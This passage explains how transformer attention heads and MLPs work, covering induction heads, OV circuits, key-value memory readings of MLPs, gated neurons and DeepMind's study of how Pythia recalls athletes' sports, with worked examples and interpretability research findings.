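In the example, the short value vectors are (2, 0) for "fluffy" and (0, 2) for "blue". Their weighted sum is (0.96, 0.96), which "value up" turns into (0, 1.92, 1.92), the same change as before.

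The papers also combine the heads differently. They join the 96 short results r¹ to r⁹⁶ into one list of 12,288 numbers and multiply it by the whole output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives a plain sum:

W_O [r¹; r²; …; r⁹⁶] = W_O¹r¹ + W_O²r² + … + W_O⁹⁶r⁹⁶

In the chapter's version, each head produces a change to the vector, and the layer adds up all the changes. Programmers prefer to combine the heads' results in a single large matrix multiplication because it runs faster. McCormick (2025), a machine learning blogger, warns that this makes the output matrix appear to mix the results of different heads, when each head makes its own addition to the vector.

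### Treating the pair as one map

As with a query, the 128 numbers in a short value vector have no fixed meaning, because only the product of the two matrices, W_O W_V, affects the rest of the network. Rotary position encoding rotates only queries and keys, so it doesn't change this. Interpretability researchers therefore study the product.

In the video's description, which digifella's *Transformer Attention Mechanism Explained* (2026) reproduces, Sanderson writes that he got the idea of a combined low-rank map from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits posts and that it made things much clearer to him. He links to the paper by Elhage and colleagues.

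Elhage and colleagues extend the map at both ends, from the embedding of a token to the scores for the next one. They call this path the output-value circuit, or OV circuit:

W_U W_O W_V W_E

W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix. The result is a grid with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. Each entry shows how much one token's score changes when the head attends fully to another token. A similar grid for queries and keys, the QK circuit, gives the attention scores.

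In a one-layer model without MLPs, these grids showed that most heads copy, meaning that attending to a word made the same word more likely to come next. Ten of the 12 heads were significantly copying according to a summary measure based on eigenvalues, which roughly tests whether groups of tokens raise their own scores. Elhage and colleagues call the measure imperfect, but it agreed with their inspection of the grids.

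This is quite different from changing the vector for "creature" to represent a fluffy one, but a one-layer model of this kind has no later layer that could use a refined meaning, so a head's output can only affect the prediction directly. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms. These heads are closer to Sanderson's example because they move a property of one word into another word's vector.

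### Two heads that work together

The best-documented mechanism of this kind needs two heads in different layers. Suppose the example continues: "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest. The fluffy". The next word is likely to be "blue", since "blue" followed "fluffy" the first time. Elhage and colleagues found that small trained models make such predictions with what they call an induction head.

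A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, so it writes information about "fluffy" into the vector of "blue". In a later layer, the induction head computes a key from that vector, so the key reflects the word before "blue". The query of the second "fluffy" matches this key, so the second "fluffy" attends to "blue". The induction head's value map then copies "blue" into the vector of the second "fluffy", which raises the score of "blue" as the next word.

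Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, write out matrices that do this in a simplified two-layer transformer. Let f and b be the embeddings of "fluffy" and "blue", with length 1 and nearly at right angles to each other. Let Φ be the product W_O W_V of the first head. After the first layer, the vector at "blue" is b + Φf. The second head's key matrix contains the term f(Φf)ᵀ, which recognises Φf and replaces it with f:

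k = f(Φf)ᵀ(b + Φf) ≈ f

The approximation holds because Φf also has length about 1 and is nearly perpendicular to b. The query at the second "fluffy" is close to f, so its dot product with this key is about 1, while its dot product with the keys of words that didn't follow "fluffy" is about 0. Larger entries in the matrices would widen the gap between these dot products and concentrate attention on "blue".

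A first-layer head can't do this alone, because its key for "blue" depends only on "blue" and its position, but the match requires the word before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it. One-layer models then improved at using earlier text, which they had hardly done before, and models with more layers improved earlier in training.

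Elhage and colleagues also gave a two-layer model random sequences of tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens, even though they couldn't rely on which words usually go together. When a token hasn't occurred before, these heads attend to the first token and do almost nothing, like the attention sinks in larger models.

The adjective example can't show this kind of cooperation. The first head's contribution, "comes after fluffy", is useful because it changes where a later head attends, though it isn't part of the meaning of "blue". Sanderson and Sun explain that attention repeats through many layers, but they describe a vector that absorbs more and more meaning from its surroundings. In trained models, part of what a vector absorbs may be there only so that another head can find it. In Claude Haiku, the head that copied information about Zambia into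 the vector at "a" did something similar.

### How much induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is the use of earlier text to make better predictions without changing the model's parameters. The team measured it by how much lower the prediction error is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and induction heads formed in the same period. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the probability the model gives the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th, on a geometric average.

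In small models without MLPs, switching off induction heads removed almost all of this benefit. Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations (experiments that disable a component to see what depends on it) for large models, and called their evidence there mainly correlational. They found suggestive examples in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that copied random sequences also helped to translate between English, French and German, by attending to the word in the other language that should come next. These few selected examples show what induction heads can do, but not how much they contribute overall.

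More recent studies confirm that induction heads matter for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models on repeated random sequences. The best induction head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98 for attending to the right token, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Switching off that head made the models worse at completing copied text, but switching off the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more. Removing a whole MLP disrupts much more of the network than removing one head, so this result doesn't show that the MLP does the copying.

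In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. The performance of a model with 3 billion parameters fell sharply but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

But in-context learning often means instead learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. A prompt might list ten words with their opposites and then ask for the opposite of an eleventh. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied such tasks in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The correct answer wasn't in the prompt, so the models couldn't produce it by literal copying.

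Researchers compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. To find function-vector heads, they gave a model prompts with shuffled answers, then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct answers. If the right answer became more likely, the head had supplied information about the task.

At first, both induction heads and function-vector heads seemed to matter. But some heads scored highly on both tests, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment without disabling those heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still hurt it substantially. On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million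 parameters, though the gap shrank as model size increased.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same division. Models that gain layers during training and models that run the same layers repeatedly both depended more on induction heads than an ordinary model did, but function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples.

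Induction heads are therefore well established as a copying mechanism, but the proposal that they account for most in-context learning is doubtful if that term includes learning tasks from examples. They may still help a model acquire the ability to learn tasks this way. Yin and Steinhardt saw many heads begin as induction heads and become function-vector heads later in training, but saw none change in the other direction. They suggest that learning the simpler induction mechanism makes the function-vector mechanism easier to learn, though this is a guess based on the order of events.

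### Shared keys and values in newer models

Sanderson and Sun say that every head has "its own distinct key, query, and value maps". This is true of GPT-3, but many later models share some of these maps between heads to save memory. GPT-3 stores 2 × 12,288 × 96 numbers per token, about 2.4 million, for the keys and values of earlier text. At two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens would need about 470 gigabytes.

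In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. If GPT-3 divided its 96 heads into eight groups of 12, it would store a twelfth as many keys and values. Meta's Llama 3 models use eight sets of keys and values per layer. In multi-query attention, an older variant, all heads share one set.

In the chapter's terms, the heads in a group share "value down", while each has its own "value up" and its own queries. The heads can therefore attend to different words and write different things, but they all use the same 128 numbers from each token.

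DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, uses multi-head latent attention instead. As McCormick explains, a shared matrix first compresses the token's vector into a smaller latent space. Each head then has its own matrices to compute keys and values from the compressed vector c:

c = W_down x, k = W_K c and v = W_V c

For each token, the model stores c, which has 512 entries, and another 64 numbers for position in each layer. Storing separate keys and values for its 128 heads would take 32,768 numbers, about 57 times as many. Each head still has its own final key and value maps, but all the heads apply them to the same compressed version of the token.

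Neither design changes how information from "fluffy" reaches "creature". Induction heads also form when heads share keys and values. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* includes Qwen2.5-1.5B among its models, and the 12 heads in each layer of that model share two sets of keys and values.

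## How one neuron could store that Michael Jordan plays basketball

Attention can add information about "Michael" to the vector of "Jordan", much as it adds information about "fluffy" to the vector of "creature". But a prompt like "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" doesn't contain the name of the sport, so the model has to supply it from its parameters. In chapter 7, Sanderson and Sun show how a single neuron in an MLP could do that.

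Sanderson calls this a toy example of how an MLP could store a fact "at least in principle", and he credits a conversation with Neel Nanda for the layout. Nanda worked on *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan et al., 2023), the study of athletes by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that the chapter opens with. The third part of the study gives the neuron as the formula ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1), though the team found that their model didn't look up athletes so simply.

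### From a name to a sport

The example needs three directions in the residual stream: M for the first name Michael, J for the last name Jordan and B for basketball. A token's vector E encodes the name Michael if its dot product with M is 1, and doesn't if the dot product is 0 or negative. J and B work the same way.

An MLP multiplies E by a large matrix, adds a list of numbers called the bias, applies a simple function to each entry and multiplies the result by another matrix:

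MLP(E) = W↓ ReLU(W↑E + b↑) + b↓

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each row of W↑ belongs to one neuron. Suppose the first row is M + J and the first entry of the bias is −1. Before ReLU, the first neuron then has the value

z = (M + J)·E − 1 = M·E + J·E − 1

| Name in the vector | M·E | J·E | z | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
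| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither name | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron is active only for the full name, so it works as an AND gate. Its output depends on the first column of W↓, which the example sets to B. For Michael Jordan, the MLP adds 1 × B to the vector, so E becomes E + B. For the other three, the neuron adds nothing. The column could also include directions for the Chicago Bulls or the number 23, and the neuron would then add all of them at once.

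ReLU changes only the last row of the table, from −1 to 0, but the gate depends on that change. For any linear function f, with or without a bias,

f(Michael Jordan) + f(neither name) = f(Michael Phelps) + f(Alexis Jordan)

if only the two names matter. Before ReLU, the table obeys this rule, since 1 − 1 = 0 + 0. An AND gate has to break it, because 1 + 0 isn't 0 + 0. Google DeepMind measures how far a neuron breaks the rule by subtracting the right side from the left, and calls the result the non-linear excess. It is 0 for a linear function, 1 for this gate and −1 for an OR gate, which is active when at least one of the names is present.

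After the MLP, the basketball direction is in the vector for "Jordan", but the model predicts the sport from the vector for "of", so another attention head in a later layer has to move the direction there. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026), a philosophy paper that reuses the example and recommends the video, includes this step. In its version, one head brings "Michael" to "Jordan", an MLP adds facts about the player, and a second head carries them to the last token.

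### What the example assumes

Sanderson and Sun list most of their assumptions before they start. They assume that the model has one direction each for "Michael", "Jordan" and basketball, that these directions are nearly perpendicular, and that an earlier attention block has combined the two name tokens in one vector. They also ignore dot products above 1.

With a bias of −1, the neuron can respond to the wrong name if the directions M and J are only nearly perpendicular. Suppose they are 85 degrees apart and both have length 1. Their dot product is then 0.087, so a vector that contains only "Michael" also registers slightly as "Jordan". The neuron's value for Michael Phelps rises from 0 to 0.087, which adds a little of the basketball direction to his vector. A bias of −1.5 would prevent this. It would also lower the output for Michael Jordan from 1 to about 0.5, or slightly more with these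 directions, but doubling the column from B to 2B would make up for that. Sanderson's −1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but a trained model would probably do better with a threshold further above the values that partial matches produce.

Attention has to combine the right names, and even the right names may not identify the person. The actor Michael B. Jordan has the same first and last name, so the neuron would make him a basketball player. Subtracting a direction for the middle initial from the row would help, because the actor's sum would then be 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. A row can therefore test for several conditions, including the absence of something, and someone who labels it "Michael Jordan" based on two of them could miss the others.

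Dot products above 1 cause a bigger problem. If Michael Phelps's vector has a "Michael" component of 2, then z = 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and the neuron adds as much basketball as it does for Michael Jordan. Making the bias more negative, say −1.5, only raises the threshold, and the neuron still responds to Phelps once his "Michael" component exceeds 1.5. No single ReLU neuron that adds the two name components can avoid this, because a large enough value of one makes up for the lack of the other.

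Three neurons can. If m and j are the strengths of the two names, and neither is negative, the smaller of the two is

min(m, j) = ½ [ReLU(m + j) − ReLU(m − j) − ReLU(j − m)]

For Phelps with a "Michael" component of 2, this gives ½(2 − 2 − 0) = 0. For Michael Jordan it gives ½(2 − 0 − 0) = 1. All three neurons have basketball in their columns, two with a minus sign. One neuron responds to either name, and the other two respond when one name's component is larger than the other's. None of them is a Michael Jordan neuron, but together they detect the full name better than the single neuron does.

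GPT-3's normalization step limits the vector's overall length but doesn't keep any particular component at 1, so whether the neuron activates for Michael Jordan would depend on what else the vector holds. Suppose the vector of "Jordan" picks up so much other information that its length doubles while the two name components stay at 1. Normalization then halves those components, and the neuron is inactive because 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 is 0.

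### A softer gate

Sanderson and Sun mention that many models use GELU instead of ReLU, and describe it as slightly smoother. GPT-2, the model on which OpenAI based the design of GPT-3, uses it too. The formula is

GELU(z) = z Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1 is below z. For the full name, the neuron's output falls from 1 to 0.84. For one name it stays at 0. For neither name it is −0.16 instead of 0, so the neuron subtracts a little basketball from almost every token in almost every text.

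The second bias, b↓, could partly correct this. Sanderson says it's hard to tell what that bias does and suggests it may do some "bookkeeping". If b↓ contains 0.16 × B, the result is 1.00 for the full name and 0 when neither name is present. But Michael Phelps and Alexis Jordan now get 0.16 each, when they should get 0.

Larger weights would help more. If training multiplied the row and the bias by 4 and divided the column by 4, the full name would give 0.9999 or more, one name would give 0, and neither name would give about −0.00003. The difference between GELU and ReLU would then no longer matter for this example. Google DeepMind also treats GELU as a soft ReLU that can make a reasonably good AND gate. The softness is a minor problem compared with components above 1, which larger weights don't fix.

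### The MLP as a key-value memory

Researchers have a name for the structure in Sanderson's example, though neither the written lesson nor the narration of the video uses it. They call it a key-value memory. With the biases left out, the whole MLP is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + … + f(kₙ·x) vₙ

Here f is ReLU or a similar function. The memory key kᵢ is neuron i's row of W↑, and the memory value vᵢ is its column of W↓. In the example, M + J is a memory key and B is its memory value. The memory coefficient f(kᵢ·x) determines how much of the memory value the MLP adds.

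The formula looks like attention, and Vaswani and colleagues pointed out the similarity in an appendix to an early version of their paper. An attention head computes its keys and values from the text, whereas an MLP uses the same memory keys and values for every text. Unlike attention weights, an MLP's coefficients don't have to add up to 1. Several neurons can be fully active at once, and with ReLU it's possible for none to be active, so an MLP can leave a vector unchanged without anything like an attention sink.

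Vaswani and colleagues tested how much these differences matter by replacing each MLP in a translation model with attention over fixed, trained keys and values, while keeping the number of parameters the same. The original model scored 25.8 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and two versions with this change scored 25.5 and 25.9. The two designs can therefore perform about equally well, at least in that small model, but the scores don't show whether either design stores facts.

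The formula itself can't show it either, because it is true of any MLP with this structure, including one with random weights. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, go further and show that every linear layer trained by plain gradient descent is a key-value memory in another sense. Training changes the starting matrix W₀ by adding one small correction after another, so the output of the finished layer is

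W x = W₀ x + (x₁·x) e₁ + (x₂·x) e₂ + … + (x_T·x) e_T

The memory keys x₁ to x_T are all the inputs the layer received during training, and the memory values e₁ to e_T are the corrections they caused. Irie and colleagues note that this isn't the only way to write a layer as a memory.

A layer can "store" its training examples as memories in the algebraic sense even when the network no longer classifies such examples reliably. In one of their experiments, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then trained it on pictures of clothing. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97 to 45 percent. Every digit from the training is still in the formula as a memory key, but so are the clothing pictures, and the corrections from the clothing pictures interfere when the network sees a digit.

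### What the memories of a trained model respond to

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, asked what the memory keys and values contain after training. They used a language model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. The MLP in each layer has 4,096 neurons, for a total of 65,536.

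The team picked 10 memory keys at random from each layer, 160 in total. They ran the model on every sentence in the training data, starting with the first word and adding one word at a time, and kept the 25 passages with the highest coefficients for each key. Graduate students in language technology then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered between 65 and 80 percent of the passages.

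In the first nine layers, most patterns were about wording, and often the passages just ended in the same word. One memory key in layer 1 responded to texts that ended in "substitutes". From layer 10 on, the patterns had more to do with meaning. A key in layer 13 responded to texts that broke off in the middle of a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows.

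This is decent evidence that memory keys respond to recognisable things, but the test was lenient. A pattern had to appear in only three of 25 passages, and only one person labelled each key. The 25 passages were also the ones that activated the key most strongly, out of a very large number, so they don't show what the neuron does at moderate levels of activity, where it may respond to something else. The average of 3.6 patterns per key also fits poorly with the idea that each neuron represents one thing. For example, one key in layer 5 responded both to texts ending in "press" and to texts about the news.

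To interpret the memory values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output matrix, as though it were the last vector, and found the token with the highest score. They compared this token with the one that followed the passage with the highest coefficient. The two should match if the memory value predicts what comes after its pattern. In layers 1 to 10 they hardly ever did. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5 percent, which is thousands of times the 0.0004 percent expected by chance, but more than 96 percent of the memory values still did not match.

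Some cases were much clearer. One memory value in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and 92 percent of its 50 strongest passages continued with that word, as in "owing in large part". Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may use a different set of directions from the final layer. If so, the output matrix is the wrong tool for reading them, and the low match rate in the lower layers is weak evidence that their memory values do nothing useful.

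The last part of the study is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that one neuron supplies a fact on its own. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In every layer, the top token of the MLP's whole output differed from the top token of every memory value in at least about 68 percent of cases. When the output did match a memory value, the shared token was a very common word like "the" or "of" 60 percent of the time.

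A rough calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose 1,000 neurons are active in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and each adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction. Their combined effect along the basketball direction is typically about √(1000/1024), or 0.99. The Michael Jordan neuron adds 1, so the others could easily cancel or double its contribution by chance. Trained columns aren't random, and some neurons are much more active than others, so the real interference could be smaller or larger. Either way, Geva and colleagues did not find a neuron adding one distinct fact while the rest of the layer was mostly inactive.

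Their study supports something narrower than the claim it is often cited for, that MLPs store facts. The patterns shown in the paper are phrase endings, grammatical relations and broad topics, and the predictions are likely next words. A neuron that promotes "part" after "in large" may well work like Sanderson's example, but it has stored something about English, not about a person.

### Detecting or recalling

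Sanderson and Sun read the first matrix row by row, as a list of questions about the vector, and the second one column by column, as a list of things to add. This is easier to follow than reading both in the same way, but the choice is theirs. Any matrix can be read by rows or by columns, and the result is the same:

entry k of W x = (row k of W)·x

W x = x₁ (column 1 of W) + x₂ (column 2 of W) + …

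Beckmann builds his argument on these two readings, which he calls feature combination and feature recall. In feature combination, a network puts simple features together to detect a more complex one, like a circle made of edges. In feature recall, one feature brings back others that the weights associate with it. In the example, "Michael" and "Jordan" combine into "Michael Jordan", which then recalls "basketball". Beckmann offers recall as a complement to combination because he thinks combination doesn't explain every case well. For example, when a model writes a biography of Michael Jordan from a short prompt, the facts of his life aren't in the prompt for it to combine.

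He concedes that the two readings are mathematically equivalent and may differ only in which one people find useful. But he also proposes a way to tell them apart, which is to divide the largest incoming weight of each output feature by the sum of all its incoming weights, ignoring signs. A ratio near 1 means that a single input dominates, which suggests recall, while a ratio near 0 suggests combination. In the toy example, the ratio is 0.5 for "Michael Jordan", which gets equal weights from two names, and 1 for "basketball", which gets its only weight from "Michael Jordan".

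The ratio works here because the model knows only one player. If it had a neuron for each of 500 players, all with the same weight to "basketball", the ratio would fall to 1/500, or 0.002. The model would still recall each player's sport in the same way, but the test would now classify it as combination. Beckmann suggests in a footnote multiplying the weights by the activity of the inputs in a given text. This would solve the problem because only one of the 500 neurons would be active for Michael Jordan. He hasn't tried either version on a trained model, and says researchers would first have to separate the model's features from its neurons.

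He also argues that his account still holds if features are spread over many neurons, because a matrix still maps one direction to another. This is right for the second matrix. But the AND gate needs ReLU, which works on each neuron separately, so how features are spread over neurons affects what the MLP can detect.

### Neurons for particular people

Sanderson and Sun warn that a single neuron very rarely represents one clean feature like Michael Jordan. Recent work suggests that such neurons are more common than this implies, at least for famous people and places.

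In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues searched seven models for neurons that respond to one person or place. They wrote several prompts about each of 200 well-known names and ranked all MLP neurons by how strongly and consistently they responded at the end of the name. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99 percent of the names. The top neuron for Barack Obama stayed the same for most misspellings and variants of his name, so the neuron can't simply be detecting two particular tokens.

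The researchers then multiplied the activity of the Obama neuron by −3. The model's score on questions about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score on questions about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. Multiplying by −3 makes a neuron subtract three times what it would normally add. This goes further than switching the neuron off, and it could damage an answer even if the model had other ways of finding it.

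A second experiment tested the reverse. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of many names, and activated the neuron for one person or place. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name. The right answer was among the five most likely next tokens in 63.3 percent of cases, compared with 1.8 percent when they activated the neuron for a different name. They chose the strength of the activation separately for each name, which probably inflated the result somewhat. Such experiments gave weaker evidence in the other six models.

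Like the first half of Sanderson's example, these neurons detect who the text is about, even if the detection takes more than an AND of two names. But while the neuron in the chapter adds the sport directly, the Obama neuron seems to add a representation of Obama, which the rest of the model can use to answer questions about his wife or his job. The experiments mostly test the neurons against prompts about other names, so the neurons may have other functions in ordinary text.

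With 1,000 features there are 499,500 possible pairs, and giving each pair its own neuron as an AND gate would take all the neurons in ten of GPT-3's layers. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a method that needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron takes input from a random group of features and activates when at least two of them are present. A later layer then checks for "Michael" and "Jordan" together by averaging all the neurons whose groups contain both. The proof assumes that only a few features are present at a time and that each is either on or off. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that small trained models do share neurons in related ways, and that their solutions depend on the architecture and on what they are trained to do. If a model used such a method, a researcher could examine every neuron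 without finding one for Michael Jordan, which is why many researchers now look for features with sparse autoencoders instead.

### Neurons with a gate

Most recent models don't use the MLP that Sanderson and Sun describe. Llama, OLMo and Gemma, among others, have gated MLPs, in which every neuron has two sets of input weights instead of one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied 12 such models. In the most common version, SwiGLU, the activity of a neuron is

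Swish(g·x) × (u·x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Swish is close to GELU in shape. The vectors g and u are both memory keys, and the neuron multiplies their results. If g is M and u is J, the neuron responds to the two names together without needing a bias. This is useful in models that have no biases, such as OLMo. Sanderson's neuron wouldn't work in them because, without its bias of −1, it would also respond to Michael Phelps.

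| Vector (strength of "Michael", "Jordan") | ReLU | GELU | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan (1, 1) | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Michael Phelps (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither name (0, 0) | 0 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Michael Phelps, strong "Michael" (2, 0) | 1 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Opposite of both names (−1, −1) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

A strong "Michael" without "Jordan" doesn't activate the gated neuron, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0. This removes the worst flaw in the original example, but the last row shows a new one, where two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. And if "Michael" is 1 and "Jordan" is −1, the neuron's activity is −0.73, so it subtracts basketball, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add its column or do nothing.

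In most of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the two input vectors were nearly perpendicular, so the neurons combine two different measurements. But the pairs they could interpret often checked for the same thing in two ways. For example, one neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "well", such as after "Oh", when both of its input vectors indicate that "well" is likely to come next. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It makes the neuron more selective because two partly independent signs have to agree. The multiplication that could join "Michael" with "Jordan" may therefore often detect a single feature more precisely. The researchers chose these example neurons, which are in the last few layers, because they were easy to interpret, so they may not be typical.

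The study also compared what neurons read with what they write. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the neurons added or removed a direction close to one they detected. The rest wrote something clearly different from both of their inputs, as a neuron that turns two names into a sport would, though what they wrote often still pointed partly in the direction of their inputs. Gerstner and Schütze think that neurons in the early and middle layers add related information, such as "Dublin" to "Ireland", and that this may be one of the first steps in recalling a fact. They haven't yet tested this by disabling the neurons.

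Research on gated models partly answers the question of dot products above 1. Large gate values seem to matter to a model that has learned to rely on them, but training can find another solution. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) examines small language models with 9 and 30 million parameters. Suppressing large positive gate values in trained models made performance worse, but models trained from the start with a different gate, in which large values have little effect, learned about as well as those with the original gate.

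A gated MLP has three matrices instead of two, so if GPT-3 had used gated MLPs with the same number of parameters, each layer would have had 32,768 neurons instead of 49,152. The model would have had fewer memories, each with a more precise condition for retrieving it.

### Many MLPs in one layer

Another common change is the mixture of experts, which replaces the single MLP of a layer with several, called experts. A small matrix, the router, computes a score for each expert from the token's vector. The layer then runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their results:

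output = p₁ × MLP₁(x) + p₂ × MLP₂(x) + …, with only the chosen experts included

The weights p come from the router's scores. Each selected expert is still a key-value memory, but its memory coefficients are multiplied by its weight in p. The memories in the unselected experts add nothing to the output.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router must also send the vector of "Jordan" to the expert that contains the neuron. The router chooses based on the whole vector, which may differ between a news report and a joke. So either the router learns to send Michael Jordan to the same expert in both, or more than one expert needs a copy of the fact. Disabling a neuron might therefore appear to delete a fact in some texts and have no effect in others.

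If GPT-3 had eight experts per layer, each as large as its present MLP, the MLPs would have about 928 billion parameters, or 94 percent of the total instead of two thirds. If only one expert were active per token, the model would still do about the same amount of calculation.

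## What the cited DeepMind study found about athletes and their sports

Mathematically, an MLP could store Michael Jordan's sport in one neuron, a few, or thousands. In the study cited at the start of chapter 7, a sequence of five posts, Nanda and colleagues tried to find out how a trained model stores it. They confirmed the outline of Sanderson's account and found strong evidence against the kind of neuron at its centre, but could not work out what the model does instead.

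### Athletes, sports and prompts

The team studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers. It was the smallest model that could name the right sport for a large number of athletes. Each prompt began with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by a sentence to complete, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Without the example, Pythia gave a lot of probability to "his" or "her" as the next word. All the athletes played baseball, basketball or American football, so the golf example didn't favour any of the three answers.

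People's names are a good test of Sanderson's idea because many people share a first or last name. A model that attached its facts to "Adam" or "Smith" alone would confuse Adam Smith with Adam Driver or Will Smith.

Google DeepMind started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata, a public database, and kept 1,500 for whom Pythia gave the correct sport a probability of more than 50 percent. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses rather than facts the model had learned. If Pythia had picked at random for 1,000 athletes whose sports it hadn't learned, about 333 picks would have been right. Requiring a probability above 50 percent should exclude most such guesses, but probably not all.

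### From two name tokens to one sport

To find the components that matter, the team took one head or MLP at a time and replaced its direct contribution to the final scores with its contribution on a prompt about an athlete in another sport. They then measured how far the scores moved from the first sport towards the second. Only a few components had much effect. The most important heads mostly attended from the last token of the prompt to the last token of the name, so the sport must already be in the vector of "Jordan". Because of the mask, that vector can't depend on the words "plays the sport of", which come later. Pythia therefore looks up the sport when it processes the name, and it does so almost as well when the name is the entire prompt.

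Head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20, counting from 0) had the largest effect. It carries the sport from the name to the last token. It also writes the sport back into the name's vector, where heads in later layers read it.

A head's value map is linear, so the team could turn L16H20 into a linear probe, a simple classifier for reading a property off a vector, without training anything:

score of a sport = u · W_O W_V (x − x̄)

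Here x is the vector at the last name token, x̄ is its average over the athletes, W_O W_V is the head's value map, and u is the row of the unembedding matrix for that sport. The sport with the highest score is the probe's answer. Replacing the rest of the model with this probe lowered accuracy from 100 to 98 percent. The full model's accuracy was 100 percent because of how the team selected the athletes. Since the probe consists of the model's own weights, it is less likely than a probe trained on examples to pick up something the model never uses.

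Researchers can use the same probe to read the vector in earlier layers and to test what happens when parts of the model are missing. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time.

| What the team kept | Accuracy after layer 6 | Accuracy after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to that layer | about 90% | 98% |
| Only the name as input, no attention from layer 2 on | 85% | 94% |
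| The same, without MLP 1 | 81% | 90% |

Removing the attention in layer 0 or layer 1, by contrast, had a catastrophic effect. Those two layers combine the tokens of the name, and most of the sport lookup then happens in MLPs 2 to 6. Ending at layer 6 is a little arbitrary. The team could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15, because accuracy kept rising gradually, with smaller gains after about layer 5. They think the later MLPs mostly strengthen the vector's existing representation of the sport.

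For names of two tokens, the first stage becomes very simple. The attention block and the MLP of a Pythia layer work side by side on the same vector, and not one after the other as in Sanderson's chapters. MLP 0 therefore sees a single token without any context, and acts as a second embedding table. When the team also held the attention weights in layers 0 and 1 fixed and left out MLP 1, the input to MLP 2 was a plain sum:

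x = F(Michael) + L(Jordan) + a constant

F is a look-up table for first names and L is one for surnames, so "Duncan" has a different vector in each role. Given the sum of a name's two vectors, the five MLPs produced the right sport for 86 percent of the two-token names in a filtered set.

This is almost exactly where Sanderson's example starts. The steps around his neuron are also well supported: attention joins the first and last names, MLPs add the sport, and attention carries it to the end of the prompt.

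Attributing the last of these steps to a single head oversimplifies it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer. Nanda and colleagues report that the heads that extract an athlete's sport do so even when the prompt asks for something else about the athlete.

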